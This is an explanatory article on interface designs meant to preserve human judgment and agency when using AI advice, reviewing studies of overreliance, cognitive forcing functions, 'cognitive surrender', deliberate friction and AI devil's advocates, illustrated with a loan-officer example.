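# Interface designs that preserve human judgment and agency

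## What is at stake when an AI tool supplies the answer

Interface designs that preserve human judgment and agency are ways of building AI tools so that users keep thinking about the question and stay in charge of the outcome. They range from a forced pause before an answer appears to a right to challenge a decision afterwards. All are responses to the observation that people who work with AI tools often accept answers they would have rejected had they thought for themselves.

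*The Value of Man in AI Man*, a field study of small-business loans, describes a lender where an AI model first recommends whether to approve an application, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then holds a short online interview with the borrower and the customer officer handling the application, and makes the final decision. Suppose an officer at such a lender opens a bakery's application and sees "decline" before reading the file. If she then declines the loan, it is hard even for her to tell whether she judged the bakery a bad risk or only failed to find a reason to disagree with the model.

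An AI tool that supplies the answer can weaken a person's judgment, which is forming and testing one's own view, or their agency, which is deciding what is done and being able to change it. A person can lose one while keeping the other. A loan officer who has full authority to approve a loan but clicks "decline" without reading the file has kept her agency and given up her judgment. A colleague who reads the file and concludes that the model has misclassified a seasonal dip as a failing business has used his judgment, but he lacks agency because his bank does not let him override the model.

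The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) observe that organisations have responded by adding people to the process pro forma. On their reading of the European Court of Justice's Schufa ruling, which concerned credit scores, this does not exempt a lender, because a decision still counts as automated if the human "draws strongly" on the system's output. They find rubber-stamping especially troubling when a company includes a person so that someone can carry the liability.

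### Two ways of going wrong

Reading every file from scratch and ignoring the model would protect the officer's judgment, but it would also throw away good advice. Researchers therefore count two kinds of error:

- **Overreliance** = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice.
- **Underreliance** = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice.

Suppose a model gives the right advice on eight of ten loan files and the wrong advice on two. The only choices are to approve or decline, so anyone who rejects the wrong advice makes the right decision.

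| What the officer does | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all ten recommendations | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 8 |
| Rejects four: one wrong, three right | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 6 |
| Rejects one, which is wrong | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 9 |

An officer who only becomes more suspicious moves from the top row to the middle one. She halves her overreliance but makes two more mistakes than before, because right and wrong recommendations look much the same on the screen and she now rejects more of both. To reach the bottom row, she has to tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones. In a study that reported only overreliance, the middle and bottom rows would look equally successful. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 measured overreliance separately,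 while only 8 did so for underreliance.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate how many beans a jar held, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a warning to verify it, with its uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that left them to work out the answer. These changes reduced overreliance but mostly reduced useful reliance too. Only the warning improved people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice, and only on the logic questions.

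In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which professional loan evaluators came closer to the bottom row. The algorithm was already highly accurate. Following it was usually sensible, and disagreeing too often made decisions worse. The gains came from a small set of cases in which evaluators caught a specific mistake, typically because the factors the algorithm highlighted did not fit together. Showing evaluators those factors barely changed how often they disagreed, but their disagreements were more often correct, and they wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones.

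The two rates don't show whether the advice changed the person's decision. If the officer would have declined the bakery anyway, and the model wrongly recommends "decline", she still counts as overrelying. Raees and Papangelis explain that some researchers therefore count only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. This measures influence more cleanly, but it requires people to record an answer before they see the AI's, which few workplaces ask them to do.

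### Fast and slow thinking

Many of the designs rest on the dual-process account of thinking, which offers one explanation of why a competent person would follow advice she could have recognized as wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the account widely known in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). It holds that people have a fast, intuitive way of reaching answers (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one that takes effort (System 2). In one influential version, people use the fast process by default and the slow one only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure.

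The standard illustration is a puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 on its own. The correct answer is five cents. Most people can work this out, but they have to doubt their first answer before they try.

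When an AI tool gives a fluent recommendation, the person using it may never doubt the answer. This risk has led to interest in cognitive forcing functions, which are steps built into a task at the moment of decision that make the person reason before going on.

Some psychologists deny that the mind divides into two systems, and others hold that intuitive and deliberate judgments follow common principles. Shaw and Nave (2026) build on the two-system account in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* but concede that it is simplistic. The designs probably do not depend on that account, because they require only that people sometimes answer without checking and that changing the task can get them to check. Whether checking improves the answer depends on the task and on what the person knows.

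People also differ in how willing they are to think hard. Need for cognition, a personality measure that John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced in 1982, is based on a questionnaire about how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. It measures inclination rather than ability, so a clever person who dislikes puzzles can score low.

### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied what happens to this picture when people have access to a chatbot. Their preprint reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. They preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

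Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, reworded to make them less familiar. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Those with AI access had a chat window running GPT-4o beside every question. They could ignore it or consult it as much as they liked, and they typed the final answer themselves. They did not know that hidden instructions, varied at random from question to question, made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, along with a short rationale.

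In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. With the chatbot, accuracy rose to 71.0% on questions it got right and fell to 31.5% on questions it got wrong. These figures include the nearly half of questions on which people never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and confidence did not fall significantly as the number of planted errors increased.

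Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender," which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but stays in charge of the whole. Nave gives the calculator as his example of offloading in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, correctly overrode it 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1% of the time.

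Those counts don't fully support the word "surrender", because the experiments did not record what people thought before they opened the chat. Someone who worked on the puzzle, settled on the tempting wrong answer and then found that the chatbot agreed would be counted as having surrendered, even though she had thought for herself. Such cases can't explain the whole result. People were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or not, so the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is an effect of the wrong advice. But 73.2% is likely an overestimate of how often people stopped thinking.

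The second experiment (485 people) tested time pressure by giving some participants 30 seconds per question. On a single question without the chatbot, they scored 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for those with unlimited time. Under the time limit, frequent users, who opened the chatbot at least twice, scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Time pressure lowered accuracy overall, but there was no reliable sign that it made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

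Participants without a time limit got 51.9% of questions right when the chatbot was available and 46.9% on the one question where it was not, which complicates any case against using AI based on these results. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, it did not leave them worse off on average. Part of the reason is surely that many people make the planted error on their own.

In the third experiment (450 people), half the participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had got each question right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). Both kinds of error therefore fell, as the bottom row of the loan table requires. Bo and colleagues' interventions mostly failed to achieve this. Still, participants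 who received payment and feedback accepted wrong advice more often than not. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so their experiment can't show which of the two caused the improvement. If it was the feedback, the improvement would be hard to reproduce among loan officers, because a bad loan may take years to default and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

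Participants who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often. Those with a higher need for cognition or better scores on a short test of fluid intelligence were less affected by whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In the first experiment, though, need for cognition was mainly linked to opening the chat less, and it did not reliably predict what people did with the advice once they had asked for it.

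### From puzzles to work

Puzzles with a built-in trap are useful for identifying people who don't check an answer, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to how often people fail to check at work. Each question has one correct answer that participants can verify in a minute with school arithmetic, which a loan officer can't do with a loan file. The participants also had no professional knowledge and used the chatbot in a single session, whereas an officer who has used a model for two years has some idea of where it goes wrong. The chatbot was wrong about half the time only because that suited the experiment, and someone who expects a chatbot to handle a short arithmetic puzzle is not foolish to accept its answer. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy, and they list the artificial setting, the single type of task and the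 lack of repeated use among their study's limitations.

Their study resembles others in this respect. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 had lay people or crowd workers as participants, and 7 used a simulated AI.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI, the AI misled teams on only 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right, and teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped. The 1.7% isn't comparable to Shaw and Nave's 80%, because it is a share of all the times a team was initially correct, so it stays low if the AI seldom errs, however gullible the team. More tellingly, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using the AI, and some strong teams ignored help they needed. If that holds in other fields, expertise alone won't protect the loan officer.

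The puzzles also test judgment far more than agency. Every participant controlled the final answer, yet most still entered the wrong one when the chatbot supplied it. A rule that a human makes the final decision would have changed nothing for them. The officer whose bank forbids him to override the model lacks agency instead, and thinking more carefully will not give him control over the decision.

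Designers and researchers of these tools disagree about the remedy. Some would make users think first, by adding a pause or asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Others would have the AI offer objections and evidence but leave the decision to the user. Those who care most about the user's skill want a tool that leaves people better at deciding without it. Advocates of adjustable autonomy would let users choose how much the system does without asking, and change that choice as they go. Opponents of all these approaches argue that help should be effortless, because attention is scarce and extra thinking has to be worth the time it takes.

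## Making users stop and think before accepting an answer

Designers who want to force a pause start from the effort that checking takes. Suppose the loan officer sees "decline" next to a list of the model's reasons. Comparing each reason with the file takes several minutes, and she would usually end up agreeing with the model anyway. After a few weeks she stops reading the reasons and judges each new file by her general opinion of the model ("it's good on restaurants").

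Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspect that people generally behave this way, and that this is why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. Some studies suggest that users take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, although designers who add one assume that users will evaluate it each time. If so, an explanation can lead users to follow wrong advice more often. An explanation gives people no motive to check it, so the interface has to prompt them to think at the moment of decision, when the officer is about to click.

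Buçinca and colleagues accept that quick pattern-matching, built up over years, is a large part of expertise, so they do not ask people to deliberate about everything. But they worry that the same habits leave experts open to bias, and that nothing in an ordinary interface interrupts those habits.

Explanations do sometimes help people judge advice, though. The professional loan evaluators in Lu's field experiment caught more of the algorithm's mistakes once they could see which factors it had relied on. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose work Welzel and Vincent summarize in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make it easier to check the advice than to solve the problem alone. This suggests making checking easier instead of forcing people to do it. Forcing is easier to justify for tasks where no explanation could make checking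 easy, which is probably true of many loan files.

### From diagnosis to AI advice

The idea comes from medicine, where the physician Pat Croskerry wrote about "cognitive forcing strategies" for clinical decisions in 2003. Diagnostic errors often happen because doctors who have all the knowledge they need are biased or put the information together badly. Medical schools can teach clinicians about common biases in the hope that they will recognize them later. Hospitals can also build a step into the decision itself, such as a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

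For example, a doctor who has decided that a patient's chest pain is a pulled muscle might have to write down why it isn't a heart attack before she can send him home. She only has to spend a minute on a possibility she had already dismissed, without being told that she is wrong.

In this example the hasty answer is the doctor's own, whereas an AI tool gives the user a finished answer, and the user may have no hunch to compare it with. Perhaps for that reason, the first forcing functions for AI tools mostly changed the timing of the advice, which gave people a chance to form a hunch before they saw it.

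### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. They chose both from lists of about ten, so someone guessing at random would find the right ingredient 10% of the time and the best complete swap about 1% of the time.

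The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that had little carbohydrate.

Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion along with a simple explanation, which listed four substitutes with the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each. One version also displayed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The three forcing designs offered the same suggestion and explanation but controlled access to them. The "on demand" design hid them behind a button. The "update" design had people decide on their own, then showed them the suggestion and let them change their answer. In the "wait" design, a message claimed for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

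None of these designs made people reason about the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that people would form a guess during the wait, or wonder why the AI disagreed with them, but participants could have spent the 30 seconds thinking about something else. Later papers sometimes describe requirements that the original designs didn't have. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), whose experiment comes later in this section, write that users had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Welzel and Vincent write that users had to choose between seeing the suggestion and seeing the AI's confidence.

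Each participant tried two interfaces, chosen at random, and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12. The researchers excluded 49 people who had mostly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs outside the comparison, which left 199 people in the analysis.

| | No AI | Simple explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
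| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to stop and think more than tripled the rate at which they found the right ingredient. The share who chose the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. But nearly half of the people without AI found the right ingredient on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the damage from the wrong suggestion.

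Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference. Catching more of the AI's mistakes improved results by 19 points on a quarter of the questions, which should have added almost five points overall, but the observed gain was one point. The most likely explanation is that forcing also led people to reject some good suggestions. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with simple explanations and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. These figures are rough because the averages include statistical adjustments, and a gap of this size could be noise. If the gap is real, the result resembles the middle row of the loan table, where an officer accepts less wrong advice but also rejects more right advice.

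On those rough figures, forcing would improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that is wrong half the time, forcing would raise accuracy from about 40% to 47%. With one that is wrong 10% of the time, it would lower accuracy from about 66% to 63%. A bank might still want forcing in the second case if one bad loan costs more than turning away several good customers, since a plain accuracy score counts all errors equally.

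The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the button, the wait or the first guess works best. People also did worse with every design than the AI would have done alone.

### Who gained, and what users thought of it

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mainly help people who already like to think. They asked participants four questions from the need-for-cognition questionnaire and split the participants by their scores into a high and a low half. The high half did better overall, choosing the best swap 44% of the time with AI help, compared with 23% for the low half.

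The researchers conclude that forcing benefited the high half more, but this depends on which part of the task is measured. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half. Both gains were significant and nearly the same size. The halves diverged only on the complete swap, where the high half improved from 2% to 11% and the low half from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. People in the low half noticed the AI's mistake about as often but seldom went on to find the best replacement. The researchers also analysed each half separately, and a significant gain in one group alongside a non-significant gain in the other does not show that the two groups differ, so the inequality they warn of is a reasonable worry that this experiment does not settle.

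The experiment's average ratings give little support to the idea that people dislike the designs that help them most, although other researchers often cite the experiment as evidence of this trade-off. On a five-point scale, trust in the AI averaged 3.91 with simple explanations and 3.72 with forcing. When people rated whether they would want to use the system frequently, the averages were 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. People found the task about equally difficult either way, though they rated the forcing designs as more complex.

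The evidence for the trade-off is correlational. Participants who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. That could happen even if forcing had no effect on what people like, because someone who trusts an AI is more likely to accept its wrong answers.

There is better evidence of dislike within the half of participants with a higher need for cognition. With forcing, their average trust fell significantly, from 3.89 to 3.56, as did their willingness to use the system, from 3.75 to 3.44. This is a little surprising, since these are the people who enjoy effortful thinking. The other half's ratings did not change significantly, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a lower need for cognition might accept, and benefit from, stricter designs than the ones they tested.

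### Asking for a particular kind of thought

Later designs give users a specific task, rather than leaving them to work out what to think about, as a delay or a button does. In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues proposed partial explanations as a forcing function. These withhold part of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to reconstruct it. Ghosh and colleagues list them among the designs that have reduced overreliance. But when Bo and colleagues tested a similar idea, leaving people to work out the answer from GPT-4o's advice, people also made less use of good advice.

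Ghosh and colleagues studied which kind of thinking an interface should prompt. In their writing tasks, the AI first produced a plan of up to six steps and then a draft based on it. Reviewing such output means judging whether the AI took the right approach, which is harder than accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five tasks, including a summary of product reviews and tidied-up council minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a step that made no sense for the task, another lacked a necessary step and the third had irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the prompts for their group, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers judged from the feedback whether each person had spotted the error, or had correctly found nothing wrong.

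One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed when it proposed that step, by picking from a list or writing an answer. Another group had to name the most critical step and work out what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions group overrelied least and the "what if" group most, a significant difference. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions is the most effective way to reduce overreliance. But the experiment does not show that it works better than asking nothing, because no prompt differed significantly from the plain "Proceed" button on overreliance, underreliance or overall accuracy.

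A second analysis in the paper makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the statistical model puts accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group, 52% in the control group and 58% in the "what if" group, which reverses the order of the raw results. It also reverses the order of the tasks, making people appear to do better on the drafts with errors than on the ones without. One possible cause is that correct and incorrect answers were coded the wrong way round in the model. Until this is resolved, even the advantage of the assumptions prompt is uncertain.

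Separate interviews with 12 people give some idea of how such a prompt could help. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. The prompt sent them back to a particular step, where they saw that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source material. Others looked at parts of the plan they had skipped, or reread the source. Half of the interviewees preferred the assumptions prompt overall, and one preferred no prompt because that let them concentrate on the task.

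People who answered both sets of questions did not catch significantly more errors than people who answered only one set, even though they rated the questions more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the extra questions divided people's attention too much.

### Friction as a general principle

Cognitive forcing functions are one kind of deliberate friction, which is any effort, delay or interruption that a designer adds on purpose. Designers usually try to remove friction, but Anna Cox and colleagues argued in 2016 for adding "microboundaries", small obstacles that interrupt an automatic action and give the person a moment to reconsider. One example is a phone app that makes its owner wait before it opens a social network. Cabitza and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI with "programmed inefficiencies", which are meant to keep the user mentally engaged.

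Some phone apps use delays to put people off opening a social network, but designers who borrow the technique for AI tools need a different goal, because a loan officer who is put off consulting a model that is usually right may make worse decisions. Chen and Gero (2026) draw this distinction in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. They want friction to move effort towards the task, and they discarded designs that only made the chatbot unpleasant, such as random capital letters and shaking text.

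Researchers collected 73 friction designs from 24 recent papers and found that most work in one of three ways. Some prompt the user to contribute something, others restrict access to the system's output, and others reshape the output so that the user has more left to do. The researchers then built two chatbots of each kind and had 24 people use all six to write short opinion paragraphs. For comparison, the same people also wrote with an ordinary chatbot and with no AI. After each paragraph, the participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

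| Way of working | Chatbot | What the user had to deal with | Ownership, compared with the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicits a contribution | Think Multiplier | Prompts of at least 20 words, replies about half as long as the prompt | +1.92 |
| Elicits a contribution | User Echo | Writing a tentative answer before the reply | +1.04 |
| Restricts access | Hold Reveal | Holding down four keys with both hands to read the reply | +1.00 |
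| Restricts access | Timer Lockout | Replies that disappear after 15 seconds | +1.21 |
| Reshapes the output | Less is More | One sentence per reply | +1.38 |
| Reshapes the output | Elenchus | Questions in place of answers | +2.25 |
| None | Writing without AI | No help | +2.71 |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, all six chatbots made people feel more ownership of their writing, and all but User Echo helped them remember more of it later. They also took more time and effort. On average, people took longer with each of the six than they did without AI, felt less ownership of the result and remembered less of it. These designs would be justified only if they led to better paragraphs, but Chen and Gero did not measure quality. They also did not test whether people caught the chatbot's mistakes, and their topics required no outside facts, which are one of the main reasons to consult a chatbot.

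The results are still useful for choosing between kinds of friction. Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout mostly gave people a new problem to manage. One participant described being preoccupied by the sudden loss of information when they wanted to develop an idea. Elenchus and Less is More left people to put the argument together themselves, and only these two helped people pick out their exact sentences afterwards. User Echo asked for the person's own idea first but then supplied fairly complete prose, which people could paste in. Chen and Gero think this may be why it did not significantly improve recall, and they infer that one early contribution may not keep someone involved. This is relevant to any design that asks people for a judgment before showing them the AI's.

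The same friction could also help or hinder depending on when it came. Elenchus's questions were useful to people who had not yet made up their minds, but they irritated a participant who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts.

Creative work may have no wrong answer to catch, so Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, distinguish "protective" friction, which prompts people to ask whether they should accept an output, from "generative" friction, which prompts them to ask what they could make from it. They gave six designers an AI brainstorming tool and degraded its suggestions by hiding every second word, releasing the words slowly or turning the idea into a metaphor. Some designers used the degraded text as a source of keywords, or came up with their own ideas during the delay. Two found all of the friction obstructive. The study had six participants,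 didn't measure the quality of their ideas and gave everyone the conditions in the same order, so it can only suggest how friction might help creative work.

### When the prompt stops being read

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Suppose that on each of 40 files a day, the bank asks the loan officer, "What would change your mind about this application?" At first she thinks about the question. By the third week she has a phrase that the system accepts, and she types it without looking. An interface can make her click, wait or write something, but none of those actions guarantees that she is thinking.

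Habituation is a particular danger for forcing functions, because they work by interrupting a routine, and an interruption that comes every time becomes part of the routine. It is also the effect that these experiments were least able to detect, because participants used each interface less than an officer would in her first morning. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study answered 13 questions with each interface, including one for practice, and spent about 15 minutes on the whole study. Ghosh and colleagues' participants saw prompts five times in an hour, and on average they examined several steps of the plan when one would have been enough. Chen and Gero's participants wrote a single paragraph with each chatbot.

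Some people evade a prompt from the start, before they have had time to get used to it. Think Multiplier required requests of at least 20 words, and one of Chen and Gero's participants padded them with strings of single letters, even though the software was supposed to reject repetition. Another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Like users who have become habituated to a prompt, they met the requirement without doing the thinking. Kocaballi and colleagues report "friction fatigue" in a designer who coped with the missing words and the delays but gave up at the metaphors. Because the metaphors always came last, the designer might have been tired or might have found them harder.

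One response is to interrupt people less often. Buçinca and colleagues propose adaptive systems that use forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the final decision. The system would have to predict those cases from the AI's uncertainty and from information about the user. This would keep prompts rare enough that people still notice them, and would avoid making people second-guess good advice. The approach is weakest when the AI is wrong with high confidence. If it wrongly rates the bakery as a bad risk and its uncertainty is low, the officer gets no prompt on the file where she most needs one.

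Designers can also make the prompt harder to answer by rote. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o generate a separate question about assumptions for each step of each plan, so a stock phrase would not fit them all. Someone in a hurry could still pick an option from the list at random. Less is More and Elenchus go further by having no separate prompt to dismiss. They give the user only a sentence or a question, so the user has to do some work to end up with a paragraph.

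Designers could also let people decide when they want friction. Several of Chen and Gero's participants wanted a chatbot that could switch between asking questions and giving direct help. OpenAI added a comparable option to ChatGPT in July 2025, called Study Mode, which takes users through a problem step by step. Kocaballi and colleagues also think users should be able to get out of friction, because people abandon tools that trap them. But one designer in their study, who pasted the AI's ideas word for word when nothing stopped her, rejected every kind of friction the researchers tried, so she would probably turn it off if given the choice.

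## AI that offers objections, evidence or options instead of a verdict

Cognitive forcing functions keep the AI's recommendation but add a step before the user can accept it. Other designers change what the AI supplies. They argue that a verdict such as "decline" lets the loan officer only agree or disagree, and that agreeing takes less work. Suppose the tool instead shows her that the bakery's takings fell for three months, that they fell in the same months a year earlier, and that the owner has never missed a payment. She then has no verdict to agree with and has to decide how much each fact counts.

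The case for showing evidence is strongest when the officer knows something the model doesn't. She may have heard that roadworks closed the bakery's street all spring. If the screen shows only "decline", she can't tell whether the closure is enough to overturn the recommendation. If it shows that most of the evidence against the bakery is its fall in takings, she can see that the roadworks explain that fall.

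### Critics and questions

*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) starts with a real exchange between a history professor and Bing's chatbot. The professor asked how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy, and the chatbot replied that the general consensus was that he was "complex and contradictory". The reply contained no error for the professor to catch. A historian would ask who produced this account, from which sources, and what other accounts exist, but most readers aren't trained to ask these questions.

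Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that knowledge workers increasingly judge and assemble material that AI produces. An assistant moves the task in whatever direction the user sets, so it never questions whether the task is worth doing. He proposes a "provocateur" that criticizes a report instead of writing it, by pointing out thin arguments, hidden assumptions and other perspectives. For example, a spreadsheet could prompt its user to state the assumptions behind a projection.

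He expects constant criticism to frustrate people, and he would rather build criticism into documents and diagrams than into a chat window. Much of his evidence comes from education, where asking students questions as they read led to lasting gains in comprehension. He concedes that these results may not carry over to professional work, and that nobody yet knows which provocations to use or how often.

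Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested a modest kind of provocation by turning explanations into questions. Suppose someone reads, "The bakery on my street failed, so bakeries are bad risks." An ordinary explanation would be, "One failure doesn't support a general claim." The question version would be, "Is one failure enough to show that bakeries are bad risks?"

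In a study by an MIT Media Lab team, a little over 200 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Those whom an AI asked questions spotted flawed statements more often than either those who got its verdict with an ordinary explanation or those who had no help. The lab reports that they were also more eager to check the information against other sources.

The AI in this experiment was always right, so its questions never cast doubt on a sound argument. The questions may also have given the answer away, since few people who read "Is one failure enough?" will conclude that it is. The experiment shows that a correct hint works better as a question than as a statement, but it doesn't show that questions protect people from an AI that is wrong. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* offers the technique to product teams as a design example, but warns that measures against overreliance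 can backfire and recommends that teams test them with their actual users.

*Questions* (2025) classifies the questions that a "reflection machine" could ask decision-makers instead of advising them. These questions are meant to improve the decision at hand, whereas tutoring assistants ask questions to build a skill. The paper presents this approach as a way to provide the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

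### Devil's advocates in groups

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view so that a group has to defend it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 in this role because an earlier study had found that groups overrely on AI more than individuals do.

The study's 350 participants formed 120 small groups and predicted whether defendants in real American cases would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and then voted. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment, RiskComp was right 37.5% of the time for those defendants and 62.5% of the time for everyone else.

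Some groups had no devil's advocate. In others, GPT-3.5 played that role, arguing against either RiskComp or the group's initial majority. It either posted three short critiques at the start or replied throughout the discussion whenever someone agreed with the view it opposed.

Only the version that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference. The evidence for the improvement is weak (p = 0.047). The researchers compared four versions with the control group on three measures, and if those twelve comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low nearly half the time.

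The devil's advocates were meant to make groups less likely to follow RiskComp when it was wrong, but Chiang and colleagues also did not find that any version changed how often this happened. If anything, groups that saw three critiques of RiskComp at the start followed its *correct* predictions slightly more often (p = 0.062). Perhaps they found the critiques weak and trusted the predictions more as a result.

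Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. People who spend a discussion answering objections may well feel less sure of the result, even if it is better.

A newer paper, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. In its experiment, 138 groups of three people had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that everyone shared and some that the other two lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. The group could identify the best one only by pooling their facts.

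In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion and could summarize it, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate. After each message, it scored each option from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be, and stepped in only if the highest score was above 70. Its only information about the candidates was what people wrote in the chat. Of the 46 groups without GPT-5, 15 agreed on the best candidate (32.6%), compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) when it wrote to the whole group and the same number when it wrote privately to each member.

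It is unclear how much of this came from dissent. Nearly everyone received a summary and most people also saw a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed more of the best candidate's privately known strengths and weaknesses (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without AI), but summaries and nudges should have that effect even if nobody objects.

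A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with GPT-5 were far more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may come from better agreement rather than better judgment.

Both experiments used tasks with a correct answer. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that most of this research does the same. Sarkar's Jefferson question has no correct answer. The best account of such open-ended work is a study of 45 knowledge workers at a US public university, which one of its researchers describes in *Nautilus*. The team interviewed the workers and analysed their chats with AI.

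One marketing professional had the AI invent customers who would dislike a planned accounting course. Their complaints revealed preferences the course's designer had missed, such as examples from several industries instead of one. An attorney had the AI look for obscure legal loopholes and ways a company might exploit them, and it found realistic kinds of misconduct that would be hard to detect.

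The researcher concludes that using AI to challenge one's own ideas can significantly improve performance. Interviews can't establish that, because they don't compare the work with the same work done without a challenge. These workers also asked for opposition, on subjects they knew well enough to tell a good objection from a bad one. People who ask for objections already suspect they might be wrong. Designers have to consider users who don't suspect this and may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

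### A dissenter everyone knows is acting

Research on human groups gives a reason to doubt devil's advocates of any kind. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* notes that people who argue a position they don't hold tend to do so superficially. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites work by Charlan Nemeth and others which found that role-played dissent lacks authenticity and that the person playing the role can lose the group's acceptance.

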